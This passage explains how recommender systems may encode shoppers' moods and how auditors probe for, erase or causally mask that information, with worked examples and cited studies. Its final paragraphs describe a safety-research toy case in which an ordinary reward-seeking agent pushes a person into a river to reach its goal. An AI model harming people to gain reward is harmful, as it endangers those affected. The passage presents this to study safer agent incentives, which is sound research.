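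H_V(S | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](S) that any probe *f* in *V* achieves

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S | no data) − H_V(S | X)

Here f[X](S) is the probability that the probe gives to the visitor's true state. If *V* contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information.

A linear probe can extract all 0.41 bits from the shop's signals, because each signal simply raises or lowers the odds. The shop could instead store each signal as two digits, picking the first by coin toss and making the second match it only if the signal fires. Each digit alone would then be random, and a linear probe would extract nothing. A small neural network that can compare the digits would still extract 0.41 bits, and so could a recommender.

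Processing data can't increase its mutual information with mood, but it can make that information easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models learn more easily from language models' representations than from counts of word sequences. Training a recommender may similarly turn months of clicks into a representation from which mood is easier to predict. An auditor who probes only the raw logs could therefore underestimate how much information about mood the recommender can use.

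*Data Checklist* also covers a version of the measure for single cases. When a depleted visitor triggers all three signals, the probability the probe assigns to the true state rises from 20% to 94%, a gain of 2.2 bits. When a depleted visitor triggers none, that probability falls, and the gain is −5.7 bits. The average gain can therefore be low even when some people's moods are easy to read.

### Counting the effort a probe needs

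Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. They imagine that Alice has both the representations and the labels, here moods, and has to send the labels to Bob, who has only the representations. The better the representations predict mood, the shorter her message can be. Bob also needs the probe to decode it, so the description length is:

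total length = bits to describe the probe + Σ −log₂ p(mood | representation)

Their "online" version avoids describing the probe directly. Alice sends the moods in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. She then uses it to compress the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(moods in block i + 1 | representations)

*t₁* is the number of moods in the first block, *K* the number of possible moods, and *pᵢ* the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The total is shorter when the probe learns from few examples.

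For 1,000 visits to the shop, the moods take about 722 bits to send if Alice and Bob know only how common depletion is, and about 309 if they also know exactly how to interpret the signals. As a rough rule, each number that a probe has to learn from 1,000 examples adds 5 bits. A linear probe with four numbers brings the total to about 329 bits, still far below 722, but one with 100 numbers brings it above 800, which is worse than ignoring the signals.

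This measure can correct a misleading accuracy score. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real grammatical tags (93.7%). By this measure, though, the real tags were easier to read, taking 163,000 bits to send compared with 267,000 for the random ones.

### Testing whether the recommender uses the information

The shop's offers also contain information about mood. A visitor who sees the gadget has a 68% chance of being depleted, and one who sees the household item has a 3% chance. The offers therefore remove 0.35 bits of uncertainty about mood, or about 85% of the 0.41 bits that the signals provide. In the earlier variant where the gadget earns €0.40 from everyone, the signals would provide the same amount of information, but the offers would provide none.

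Offers might also reveal mood only because depleted people visit late, when everyone gets different offers, so a stronger test changes the information about mood and watches what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted grammatical information from language models' representations and measured the effect on their word predictions. It found that a high probe score did not mean that a model used the information. To run this test on a frozen recommender, the auditor can calculate a mood direction *d*, the average representation in bad moments minus the average in calm ones, and remove it from a representation *u*:

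u′ = u − [(u · d) / (d · d)] d

The auditor then compares the offers the recommender picks from *u* and *u′*, without showing the offers to anyone. The auditor can also run the test in reverse, by adding *d* to a calm person's representation and checking whether the offers change. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) develop more refined tools for adjusting features inside recommenders, though neither concerns mood.

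These tests need controls too, because any change to a representation may alter the offers. In the shop, replacing the three signals of a depleted visit with those of a randomly chosen calm visit changes the offer 81% of the time. Replacing them with the signals of another depleted visit changes it 19% of the time, and the gap between these figures is the evidence that the recommender uses mood.

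*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows how much such controls matter. In two of three cases with INLP, an older deletion method, removing random directions hurt a language model more than removing the target information did. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. The study also added the correct information back to check that performance recovered. An auditor could similarly give the recommender each person's reported mood after the deletion and see whether the original offers return.

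A mood direction will often also encode other things, such as how late it is. If removing the direction changes the offers, the auditor should repeat the test on visits made at the same hour and look at which offers changed.

### Published probes of recommenders

Most published probes of recommenders test for gender. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) froze MultVAE, a neural network that compresses each user's history into a short list of numbers and recommends items from it. The network had learned from the film ratings of 6,040 people in one dataset (MovieLens-1M) and the music listening of 19,972 people in another (LFM-2b), without information about their gender. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for women and men, so guessing scores 50%.

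In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) probed the same model for gender and age, using a smaller music sample. *LEGO* (2025) compared MultVAE with two other recommenders, NCF and LightGCN. The table gives scores from before any attempt to remove the information.

| Study | Recommender | Data | Balanced accuracy for gender |
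|---|---|---|---|
| Ganhör and colleagues | MultVAE | Films, 6,040 users | 71% |
| Ganhör and colleagues | MultVAE | Music, 19,972 users | 72% |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MultVAE | Films, 6,040 users | 70% |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MultVAE | Music, 8,663 users | 67% |
| *LEGO* | NCF, LightGCN, MultVAE | Films, about 1,000 users | 66%, 63%, 66% |
| *LEGO* | NCF, LightGCN, MultVAE | Films, about 6,000 users | 76%, 71%, 72% |

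These scores are well above chance but far from perfect. If men and women are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, guesses that are right 71% of the time provide about 0.13 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 1. The age probe was even weaker. Its average errors were about 9 years for film users and 5 for music users, which is probably only slightly better than guessing the average age for everyone.

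Purchases can also reveal events in people's lives. In an Amazon study, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) built representations from the purchases of 5,027 American consumers. They broke these down into patterns of behaviour without labels, and a language model named each pattern. Another model then picked the patterns relevant to a description such as "new parent". Ranking people by those patterns gave an average AUROC of 0.715 for identifying new parents and people who had moved house. Each representation covered six months, much longer than a mood lasts, and the researchers did not study how the patterns change over time.

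Recommendations can reveal personal traits of the people who receive them. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 76% for gender, 47% for seven age groups and 21% for 21 occupations on MovieLens-1M. The gender result is only slightly better than guessing "male" for everyone, since 72% of the people in that dataset are men.

No published study, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have probed a recommender's user representation for mood reported at a known moment, and none appears to have scored a probe for personality. The gender scores are a poor guide to how a mood probe would score, because gender can influence years of choices while one evening's bad mood affects only the latest few. The phone studies' weak results suggest a low score, but a large recommender learns from far more behaviour than those studies had.

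### How a low or high score can mislead

A low score doesn't prove that the mood information is gone. A linear probe can't detect any of it in the shop's paired digits, and noisy mood reports can lower the score almost as much. With the earlier questionnaire, which is right 80% of the time, the three signals still provide 0.41 bits about visitors' actual states but only 0.11 bits about their answers, so nearly three quarters of the information seems to be missing when the answers are used to measure it. *MeloTune* (2026), which describes a music system that predicts listeners' moods, acknowledges that treating listeners' reports as the truth mixes the model's errors with listeners' own errors about how they feel.

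Too few participants can also hide a real effect. Suppose the AUROC varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 people, the margin of error on the average is about 0.07, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a true score of 0.57 from guessing. With 200 people, the margin is about 0.02. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of independent examples. A hundred reports from one person are not independent, so recruiting more people usually helps more than collecting more reports from the same people.

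The auditor can test whether the probe is sensitive enough by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the representations. If the probe misses an added signal of 0.05 bits, its failure to find mood doesn't show that the representations contain less than 0.05 bits of information about mood.

A high score can be a false alarm, as in the shop where the gadget earns €0.40 from everyone. If the company responded by deleting late-night activity, it might make its recommendations worse without changing how it responds to anyone's mood. But the mood information could become useful to the recommender as soon as the company adds a product that sells better to depleted people, so the auditor should test again whether the recommender uses it when the catalogue or the training target changes.

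### The privacy cost of the labels

Collecting enough mood reports is intrusive. Zhang and colleagues sent their students 10 to 15 questions a day for about four weeks, and the students answered around seven on each day they took part. A shop that did the same would recreate the kind of record it had deleted. People may also be least willing to answer when they feel worst, which would leave out the moments that matter most.

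The probe is also a privacy risk, because it can estimate the moods of customers who never agreed to take part. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who train a classifier on users who have disclosed a private attribute and then infer it for others. An auditor's mood probe works in the same way. It might also be useful to other firms, since *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) points out that companies often share user representations with them. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, though it also helps a company find and remove the patterns that reveal them.

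An outside auditor could reduce these risks by keeping customers' mood reports away from the company, giving it only overall scores, and deleting the reports and the probe afterwards. But the scores apply only to the frozen version of the recommender that was tested. To check a new version without asking customers again, the auditor would have to keep the reports, run the customers' old behaviour through the new version, and compare the results with those reports.

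## Erasing mood from the representation

A company that finds mood in its user representations can try to erase it while keeping the rest of each customer's history usable. The two main methods are adversarial training, which penalises the recommender whenever another network can predict the variable from its representations, and linear erasure, which edits the finished representation with a formula. Nearly all the published tests concern gender or race, so any conclusion about mood is an inference from them.

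### Training against an adversary

Ganhör and colleagues, whose probes found gender in the MultVAE recommender, also built a version called Adv-MultVAE that tries to forget it. MultVAE has an encoder, which produces the user representation, and a decoder, which turns it into recommendations. Adv-MultVAE adds an adversary, a small network that guesses the user's gender from the representation. The training objective is:

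min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary: L_rec − L_adv

L_rec is the recommender's error and L_adv is the adversary's error. The adversary increases the expression by guessing more accurately. The encoder decreases it by producing representations that make those guesses less accurate without making the recommendations worse.

A technique called gradient reversal lets all three parts train together:

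1. The encoder turns a user's history into a representation.
2. The decoder recommends items from the representation, and the adversary guesses the user's gender from it.
3. The training program calculates gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the errors.
4. It adjusts the decoder and the adversary to reduce their own errors.
5. It multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it back to the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the guesses worse. A larger λ puts more weight on forgetting.

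A shop could apply the method to customers' mood reports instead of their gender. Escobedo and colleagues extended it to attributes measured on a continuous scale, which would suit mood ratings.

Ganhör and colleagues trained the system on about a million film ratings and, separately, on 2.8 million music-listening records. They froze the trained system and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict gender from its representations. They measured recommendation quality by NDCG, which gives more weight to relevant items near the top of the list.

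| Data | Attacker's balanced accuracy, MultVAE | Attacker's balanced accuracy, Adv-MultVAE | NDCG, MultVAE | NDCG, Adv-MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 70.7% | 57.2% | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Music | 71.7% | 60.9% | 0.211 | 0.206 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over guessing on films and half on music. The small loss in quality came mostly from which version of each model the researchers tested. They used MultVAE from its best point in training, but Adv-MultVAE from near the end, when the adversary was performing worst. MultVAE trained for equally long scored 0.591 and 0.206, which was not significantly different from Adv-MultVAE, so partial erasure itself caused almost no loss in quality.

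### Why beating the adversary is not enough

On the film data, the adversary's score fell close to 50%, but newly trained attackers always did better. A company that checked only the adversary's score would have wrongly concluded that the representation no longer contained information about gender.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem in text. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race, which they inferred from dialect. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. A new attacker with the same design was right 56.0% of the time on the same tweets and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the training. Without adversarial training, an attacker was right 64.5% of the time.

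The researchers then tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries together only reduced the attacker's score from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten, the network could not learn its main task.

The attacker may succeed where the adversary failed partly because it trains on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trains against one that changes at every step. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the network had seen too few times to adjust properly. Something similar could happen with mood, because a customer's worst evenings are rare and may involve unusual behaviour.

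### Linear erasure and what LEACE proves

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the variable, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats this with a new probe until the probes fail. This can remove a lot of other information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove grammatical categories from a language model's representations. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and probes still did slightly better than guessing.

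Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17. It rests on a proof that linear probes fail exactly when every group has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. If calm and depleted visitors have the same average representation, the probe's average output is the same for both. Any variation around that average only adds to its expected error, so the probe can do no better than give everyone the same prediction.

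LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(u) = u − W⁺PW(u − ū)

Here *u* is a visitor's representation and *ū* is the average one. *W* rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no variable such as calm or depleted, LEACE removes one direction. An auditor testing whether a recommender uses mood might instead subtract the mood direction, which also makes the averages equal but generally changes the representations more than LEACE does.

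Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from representations of short biographies. Linear probes could then predict gender no better than chance, and the accuracy of a model that predicted people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the model predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession model on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A recommender that keeps training on sales could recover some of its old behaviour in the same way.

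### Two numbers whose product is the mood

LEACE does not protect against a model that combines numbers nonlinearly, as a small neural network could with the shop's paired digits. Suppose a representation contains two numbers. The first is +1 if the visit is late at night and −1 if it is early in the morning. The second is +1 if the customer usually shops late and −1 if they usually shop early. Suppose also that customers are depleted exactly when they shop at an hour that is unusual for them, and that all four combinations of the two numbers are equally common.

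| This visit | Usual habit | Product | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Calm |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Calm |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Depleted |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Depleted |

Each number averages zero among calm visitors and zero among depleted ones, so LEACE removes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives every visitor a 50% chance of being depleted, but multiplying the two numbers reveals the state every time. A neural network can recover the state without multiplying, because the sum of the numbers is 2 or −2 for calm visitors and 0 for depleted ones.

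Even for linear rules, the guarantee covers only the kinds of error that probes normally minimise in training, not the number of correct answers. A hand-picked linear rule that classifies everyone as depleted unless both numbers are +1 is still right in three cases out of four.

To hide mood in this example, the shop would have to delete one of the two numbers, losing either the hour of the visit or the customer's habits. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering the removed information without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the engineers know in detail how the data arose.

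Linear erasure can also fail when the recommender has another input. Suppose 80% of depleted visits and 20% of calm ones are late, and one number in the erased representation has these averages:

| | Calm | Depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Late visits | 0 | 3 |
| Earlier visits | 5 | 8 |
| All visits | 4 | 4 |

The overall averages match, so the representation passes LEACE's test. But if the ranking model also receives the hour, it can add 5 to the number for late visits. The averages are then 5 for calm visitors and 8 for depleted ones at any hour, so the model can again use the number to predict mood.

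He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this problem in chest X-rays. A hospital might share image representations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is common among patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, an attacker using the representations alone did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the representations still revealed who had a tube. He, Li and colleagues prove that when the two variables are related, linear erasure can't protect the sensitive variable both overall and within each diagnosis unless it also destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis.

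The alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis and leaves in whatever can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. This is reasonable for a hospital but would suit a shop badly. If the shop is predicting gadget sales, the method would keep whatever a customer's likelihood of buying gadgets reveals about their mood, which is the information that leads to exploitation.

### What erasure costs

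*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that hiding a group variable forces a predictor to make errors if the outcome is more common in one group than the other. A simple version of the result is:

average error for calm visitors + average error for depleted visitors ≥ difference between their average outcomes

If predictions are independent of mood, their average is the same in both states. The average error in each state is at least the distance between this shared average and the true one, so the two errors add up to at least the gap between the true averages. In the imaginary shop, calm visitors buy the gadget 2% of the time and depleted ones 12%. Without information about mood, the best estimate for everyone is 4%, which is 2 percentage points too high for calm visitors and 8 too low for depleted ones. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives the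 extreme case, in which the outcome is the hidden variable itself. The two errors then add up to at least 1, the whole range of the outcome, although a predictor given the variable would make no errors.

Complete erasure would reduce the shop's earnings from €0.60 per visit with three signals to €0.50. This loss is intended, since the extra €0.10 came from selling gadgets to depleted people. If a company says it has erased mood completely and lost no sales, either mood never helped it sell anything or the recommender can still use it. Erasure would also stop harmless uses of mood, such as choosing quieter songs for a stressed listener.

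### Newer methods against stronger attackers

RAID, a 2025 method from Feng and colleagues, first trains the recommender normally, then pulls the representations of women and men towards a common distribution without using an adversary. On the film data, the standard attacker scored 50% when predicting gender from each of the three recommenders they tested. Ranking quality fell by about 6% on average across all their datasets.

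They also attacked one of the film recommenders with decision trees, ensembles of models and deeper neural networks. None predicted gender with more than 53.5% balanced accuracy. One scored only 41%, but unless that was a chance result of the test, an attacker could reverse its guesses to reach 59%.

RAID was less effective on a music dataset of 130,046 people. With the LightGCN recommender, it lowered the standard attacker's score only from 73.1% to 64.4%. Adversarial training on the same data raised the score to 77.9% with LightGCN, and from 71.6% to 98.2% with another recommender, NCF. This may be because gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the adversary's predictions wrong, not uncertain. The encoder can then store gender very clearly in a form that the current adversary misclassifies but a new attacker can be trained to classify correctly.

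*LEGO*, also from 2025, erases several attributes by reducing an estimate of the mutual information between each one and the representation. It reports that erasing attributes one after another can bring back those erased earlier, so it makes a separate version of the representation for each attribute and blends the results. It also notes that retraining a recommender from scratch does not help, because the attribute was never an explicit part of the recommender's data. A shop that wanted to erase stress and fatigue would face both problems.

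The more demanding tests of 2026 used language models' representations of text, not shopping histories. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used several kinds of nonlinear model to try to recover race or gender after earlier methods had been used to erase it. Even with the best of those methods, the models could still predict race or gender at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are completely unrelated. It brought the models' predictions close to chance.

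*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) introduced a method that loses less of the other information. An encoder removes the attribute, and a decoder has to rebuild the original representation from what is left plus the attribute's true value. This pushes the encoder to keep everything else. When models could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance in the paper's data, they could still predict profession with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% after Obliviator.

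So newer methods withstand stronger attackers better, at least for gender and race. But Simai and colleagues base their guarantee on the assumption that everything worth keeping is independent of the erased variable. This is doubtful for mood, since tired people shop later and want different things. They accept that without that independence, no method can keep all the useful information and erase all the rest, though in their simulations a weak dependence did little damage.

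### Too few labels, and noisy ones

All these methods need examples labelled with the variable they are to erase, which for mood means customers' own reports.

Suppose a representation has 200 independent numbers with equal variance, and mood shifts them just enough for the best linear probe to reach an AUROC of 0.57, about the level of the phone studies. The shop fits LEACE to 1,000 mood reports, 20% of them from depleted visitors. With so few reports, random differences between the two groups are much larger than the real one, so LEACE removes a direction that has little to do with mood. On new visits, the AUROC falls only from 0.570 to about 0.568. With 100,000 reports, it falls to about 0.53.

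The shop might not notice this failure. As He and colleagues explain, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so the shop would have to test the erasure on reports it had set aside.

Errors in the answers that are unrelated to behaviour shrink the measured difference between the groups without changing its direction, so LEACE would still find the right direction with enough data. With a questionnaire that is right 80% of the time, the shop would need nearly four times as many reports for the same precision. Errors that depend on mood do more harm, as do missing reports from people's worst moments. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race reduced accuracy on the main task more when the sample of tweets was skewed.

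The shop also has to decide whether to subtract each customer's average from their reports before erasing mood. Doing so may leave Omar's lasting distress in place. Without that step, the erasure may mostly remove differences between people and leave Clara's bad evenings detectable.

### The next click

A mood report may be out of date within an hour, and the signals that reveal mood may change during a visit, from the time of day the shopper arrived to how they scroll and type. An eraser fitted to representations from the start of a visit could therefore miss mood twenty clicks later, so the shop would need mood reports from every stage. The shop would also have to refit the eraser whenever it retrained the recommender.

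Even perfect erasure of mood from the stored representation works only until new behaviour arrives. Suppose the shop removes all trace of mood overnight, but its ranking model also reads scrolling and typing speed from the current visit. The shop can still recover 57% of the value of knowing mood, the same as in the earlier example with only two signals.

To prevent this, the shop would have to run the eraser after every click on all the ranking model's inputs together, including the hour and the latest purchase. Erasing mood from each input separately would miss information that appears only when inputs are combined, such as in the product of two numbers.

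## Training with mood and deciding without it

Erasure tries to remove mood from the data a recommender uses, while the causal approach keeps the data unchanged and tries to remove mood's effect on the decision. In the simplest version of the causal approach, the company gives the model customers' moods during training, then has it treat all customers as if they were in the same mood when it makes decisions.

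### What a missing variable does to the others

Omitted-variable bias is the error that arises when a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with the model's inputs. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, illustrates it with an invented society. Everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but immigrants earn 500 less because of prejudice. They also tend to have less education. A model fitted to ten people's salaries without their ethnicity gives:

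salary = 602 + 128 × years of education

This overstates the value of education, because education partly stands in for being a native. A model fitted with ethnicity recovers the true figures. Žliobaitė then replaces the ethnicity term with its average, −250, which gives everyone 750 plus 100 per year of education. Someone with one year of schooling gets 850 under this rule, compared with 730 under the model that ignored ethnicity.

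For a model with one input *x* and one omitted variable *s*, the general formula is:

estimated effect of x = true effect of x + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

β is the effect of *s* on the outcome, and the last term is the bias. Collecting more data does not reduce it. It disappears only if *s* has no effect or is uncorrelated with *x*. The comparison that Tschantz describes, between models trained with and without the sensitive variable, detects this bias.

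### Train then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, turn this idea into a procedure for yes/no decisions, which they call "train then mask":

1. Train the most accurate classifier possible, with the sensitive variable among its inputs.
2. Give that variable the same value for everyone.
3. Shift the scores by whatever constant makes the masked classifier most accurate on data set aside for this purpose.

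The experiment compared three kinds of classifier. One was trained with the sensitive variable but made decisions without it, one used the variable for both, and one was trained without it. The table shows each linear classifier's accuracy and the gap between two groups in how often it gave a positive result.

| Prediction (sensitive variable) | Variable used | Variable deleted | Train then mask |
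|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 82.5%, gap 17 points | 82.4%, gap 16 points | 82.3%, gap 9 points |
| Good credit risk (age) | 75%, gap 26 points | 73%, gap 23 points | 74%, gap 19 points |
| Reoffending (race) | 76.8%, gap 35 points | 76.5%, gap 22 points | 76.6%, gap 20 points |

Masking always reduced the gap more than deletion did, with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the reoffending data deletion alone achieved most of the reduction.

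Ghili and colleagues also propose a way to detect proxies. If the full classifier ranks one woman above another and the new classifier reverses their order, some inputs have probably changed weight to stand in for sex. Masking reversed no pairs with linear classifiers, but with neural networks it reversed between 6% and 26%, only somewhat fewer than deletion did. The guarantee requires that the sensitive variable not change how the other inputs rank people within a group. That condition is doubtful for a recommender, since the same click may mean different things in different moods.

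### The shop with mood averaged out

The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a similar method, and insurance researchers have since developed it for pricing. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show that the ordinary and corrected predictions differ only in how they weight the sensitive variable. In the shop, the ordinary value of an offer weights each mood by its probability given the visitor's signals, as in the worked example. The masked value uses the same weights for everyone:

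masked value of offer a = Σₛ p(s) · r(x, s, a)

*r* is what offer *a* earns from a visitor with signals *x* and mood *s*. The weights *p(s)* are 80% for calm and 20% for depleted, so the gadget is worth:

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.20 = €0.40

The household item is worth €0.50, so everyone sees it, including visitors who trigger all three signals. The signals still reveal mood as well as before, but they no longer affect the offer. The shop's earnings fall from €0.60 to €0.50 per visit, the same as after complete erasure. Unlike erasure, masking lets the shop keep using any effect of the signals on sales that is unrelated to mood.

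The result depends on which constant mood the shop assigns to everyone. If it scored everyone as depleted, it would value the gadget at €1.20 and show it to every visitor. Averaging also fails in the earlier variant where the gadget earns €2.00 from each depleted visitor. The gadget's average value there is €0.56, so the masked shop shows it to everyone. Scoring everyone as calm gives €0.20 and keeps the gadget off the page.

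*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) proposes both kinds of correction for race, one that averages race out and one that scores Black defendants as if they were white. In data from New York City's pretrial system, both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. To limit exploitation, scoring everyone as calm is the better choice, because it values each offer by what people would buy when calm. But it would ignore a customer's greater need for flowers after a quarrel.

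A newer rule, in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), gives more weight to behaviour. In the paper's example, as a customer's behaviour becomes riskier, the price rises to the riskier group's price and then above it. An insurer may want this, but a shop that used the same rule might again treat people who act tired as tired.

### When the mood labels are wrong

Masking needs mood labels for training, and errors in them can undo it completely. Suppose the shop gets its labels from the questionnaire that is right 80% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to the signals. A visitor who triggers two signals has a 50% chance of being depleted. An answer of "depleted" raises this to 80%, and an answer of "calm" lowers it to 20%. Since 32% of all visitors answer "depleted", averaging over the answers gives:

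0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 20% = 39%

This is above the 30% threshold, so the model's estimate of the gadget's value is €0.59 and it still shows the gadget. For visitors who trigger three signals, the average is 86%. The masked shop therefore makes exactly the same offers as the shop that deleted its mood score. The signals contain information about mood that the questionnaire missed, and the model keeps using it. To end the targeting entirely, the questionnaire would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

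Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same problem in psychology. Researchers who control for an imperfectly measured variable often wrongly conclude that another variable has an effect of its own. The error rate approaches 100% in some cases. It is highest in large samples, so a shop could not solve the problem by collecting more reports of the same quality.

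The shop can correct for errors in the labels if it knows how often they occur. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) have a trusted third party hold labels with noise deliberately added and train the model, so that the insurer never sees them. They derive estimates for both known and unknown amounts of noise. With mood, however, no fully accurate measure exists to check the questionnaire against.

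The shop would not need a report from every customer. Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that learns from all customers' records and uses the sensitive variable where it is available. On synthetic data, it greatly outperformed a model trained only on complete records.

### From mood to offer

Even with perfect labels, masking can leave offers that depend on mood. Suppose the gadget earns an extra €0.20 per showing at night, whatever the visitor's mood, because parents shop once their children are in bed. A masked model estimates its value at €0.60 at night and €0.40 earlier, and shows it to everyone at night. The model no longer infers mood from the hour, but mood still affects when people shop. Because 80% of depleted visits and 20% of calm ones are at night, the gadget reaches mostly the same vulnerable people as before.

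A causal graph makes this easier to see. Each arrow in the graph runs from a cause to something it affects:

- lasting tastes → behaviour and purchases
- mood → behaviour and purchases
- behaviour → offer
- offer → purchases and later mood

Masking corrects what the model learns about purchases, but mood can still affect the offer by changing the user's behaviour. The offer can then fail the within-person test, which is based on counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues prove that a system is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute, here mood, does not affect.

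They warn that such information is scarce for demographic attributes. It is easier to find for mood, because tonight's quarrel cannot have changed what Clara bought last year. A shop could pass the test for temporary moods, without any mood labels, by using only older records to choose offers. But it would then ignore what she did during the current visit, such as looking at three tents, and it would not protect Omar, whose distress has probably shaped his whole history.

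To use data from the current visit, a shop has to estimate what Clara would have done if she had been calm. Suppose calm customers scroll through an average of 5 screens a minute and depleted customers through 8, and that on Friday Clara is depleted and scrolls through 16.

1. Use the causal model to work out what is particular to Clara that evening. If depletion adds 3 screens for everyone, the other 13 are due to her.
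2. Set her mood to calm.
3. Recalculate her behaviour, which gives 13 screens a minute, and choose the offer from that.

If the shop counts anything above 12 as fast scrolling, Clara still qualifies. But depletion might instead multiply everyone's speed by 1.6, which fits the same two averages. Her calm speed would then be 10, so the shop would treat her differently. More data might rule out one of these models. But as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of equations fit any data, even data from experiments, so an auditor can never fully verify the counterfactual.

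They tried the method on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. One version subtracted the part of each student's test scores and earlier grades that race and sex predicted, and used only the remainder. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used all the data. To test whether the models that used grades and scores directly were fair, they assumed that their own causal graph was true.

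Recent work tries to rely on less causal knowledge. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available and reviews methods that need only part of one. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) accepts that the data may only narrow the effects to a range. For example, a shop could report that calming its depleted visitors would change between 10% and 60% of their offers, which would at least rule out the claim that mood makes no difference.

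*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) aims for counterfactual fairness in recommenders built on language models. Because trying every counterfactual prompt is impractical, it measures how well a classifier can recover the sensitive attribute. This is in effect a probe and has the same risk of false alarms.

### Who decides which paths are legitimate

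Blocking every path by which mood affects offers would stop a shop from showing flowers to someone who searches for them after a quarrel. Path-specific fairness blocks only some paths. The shop might let mood affect offers through what customers search for, but not through how fast they scroll.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes two starting points. The sceptical view forbids all influence of the protected attribute except through approved variables, while the benevolent view permits all influence except through variables named as proxies. When mood is redundantly encoded, the benevolent view is a poor fit because a company would have to find and name hundreds of weak signals. Under the sceptical view, the company would have to justify each signal it wants to keep.

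*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which causal paths to allow. A shop that makes this decision for itself could approve scrolling speed as a sign of "interest" and continue as before.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address the arrow from the offer to later mood. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method trains a system on the rewards it would have earned if its actions had not affected the delicate part.

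In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way, because training calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still blocking it. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

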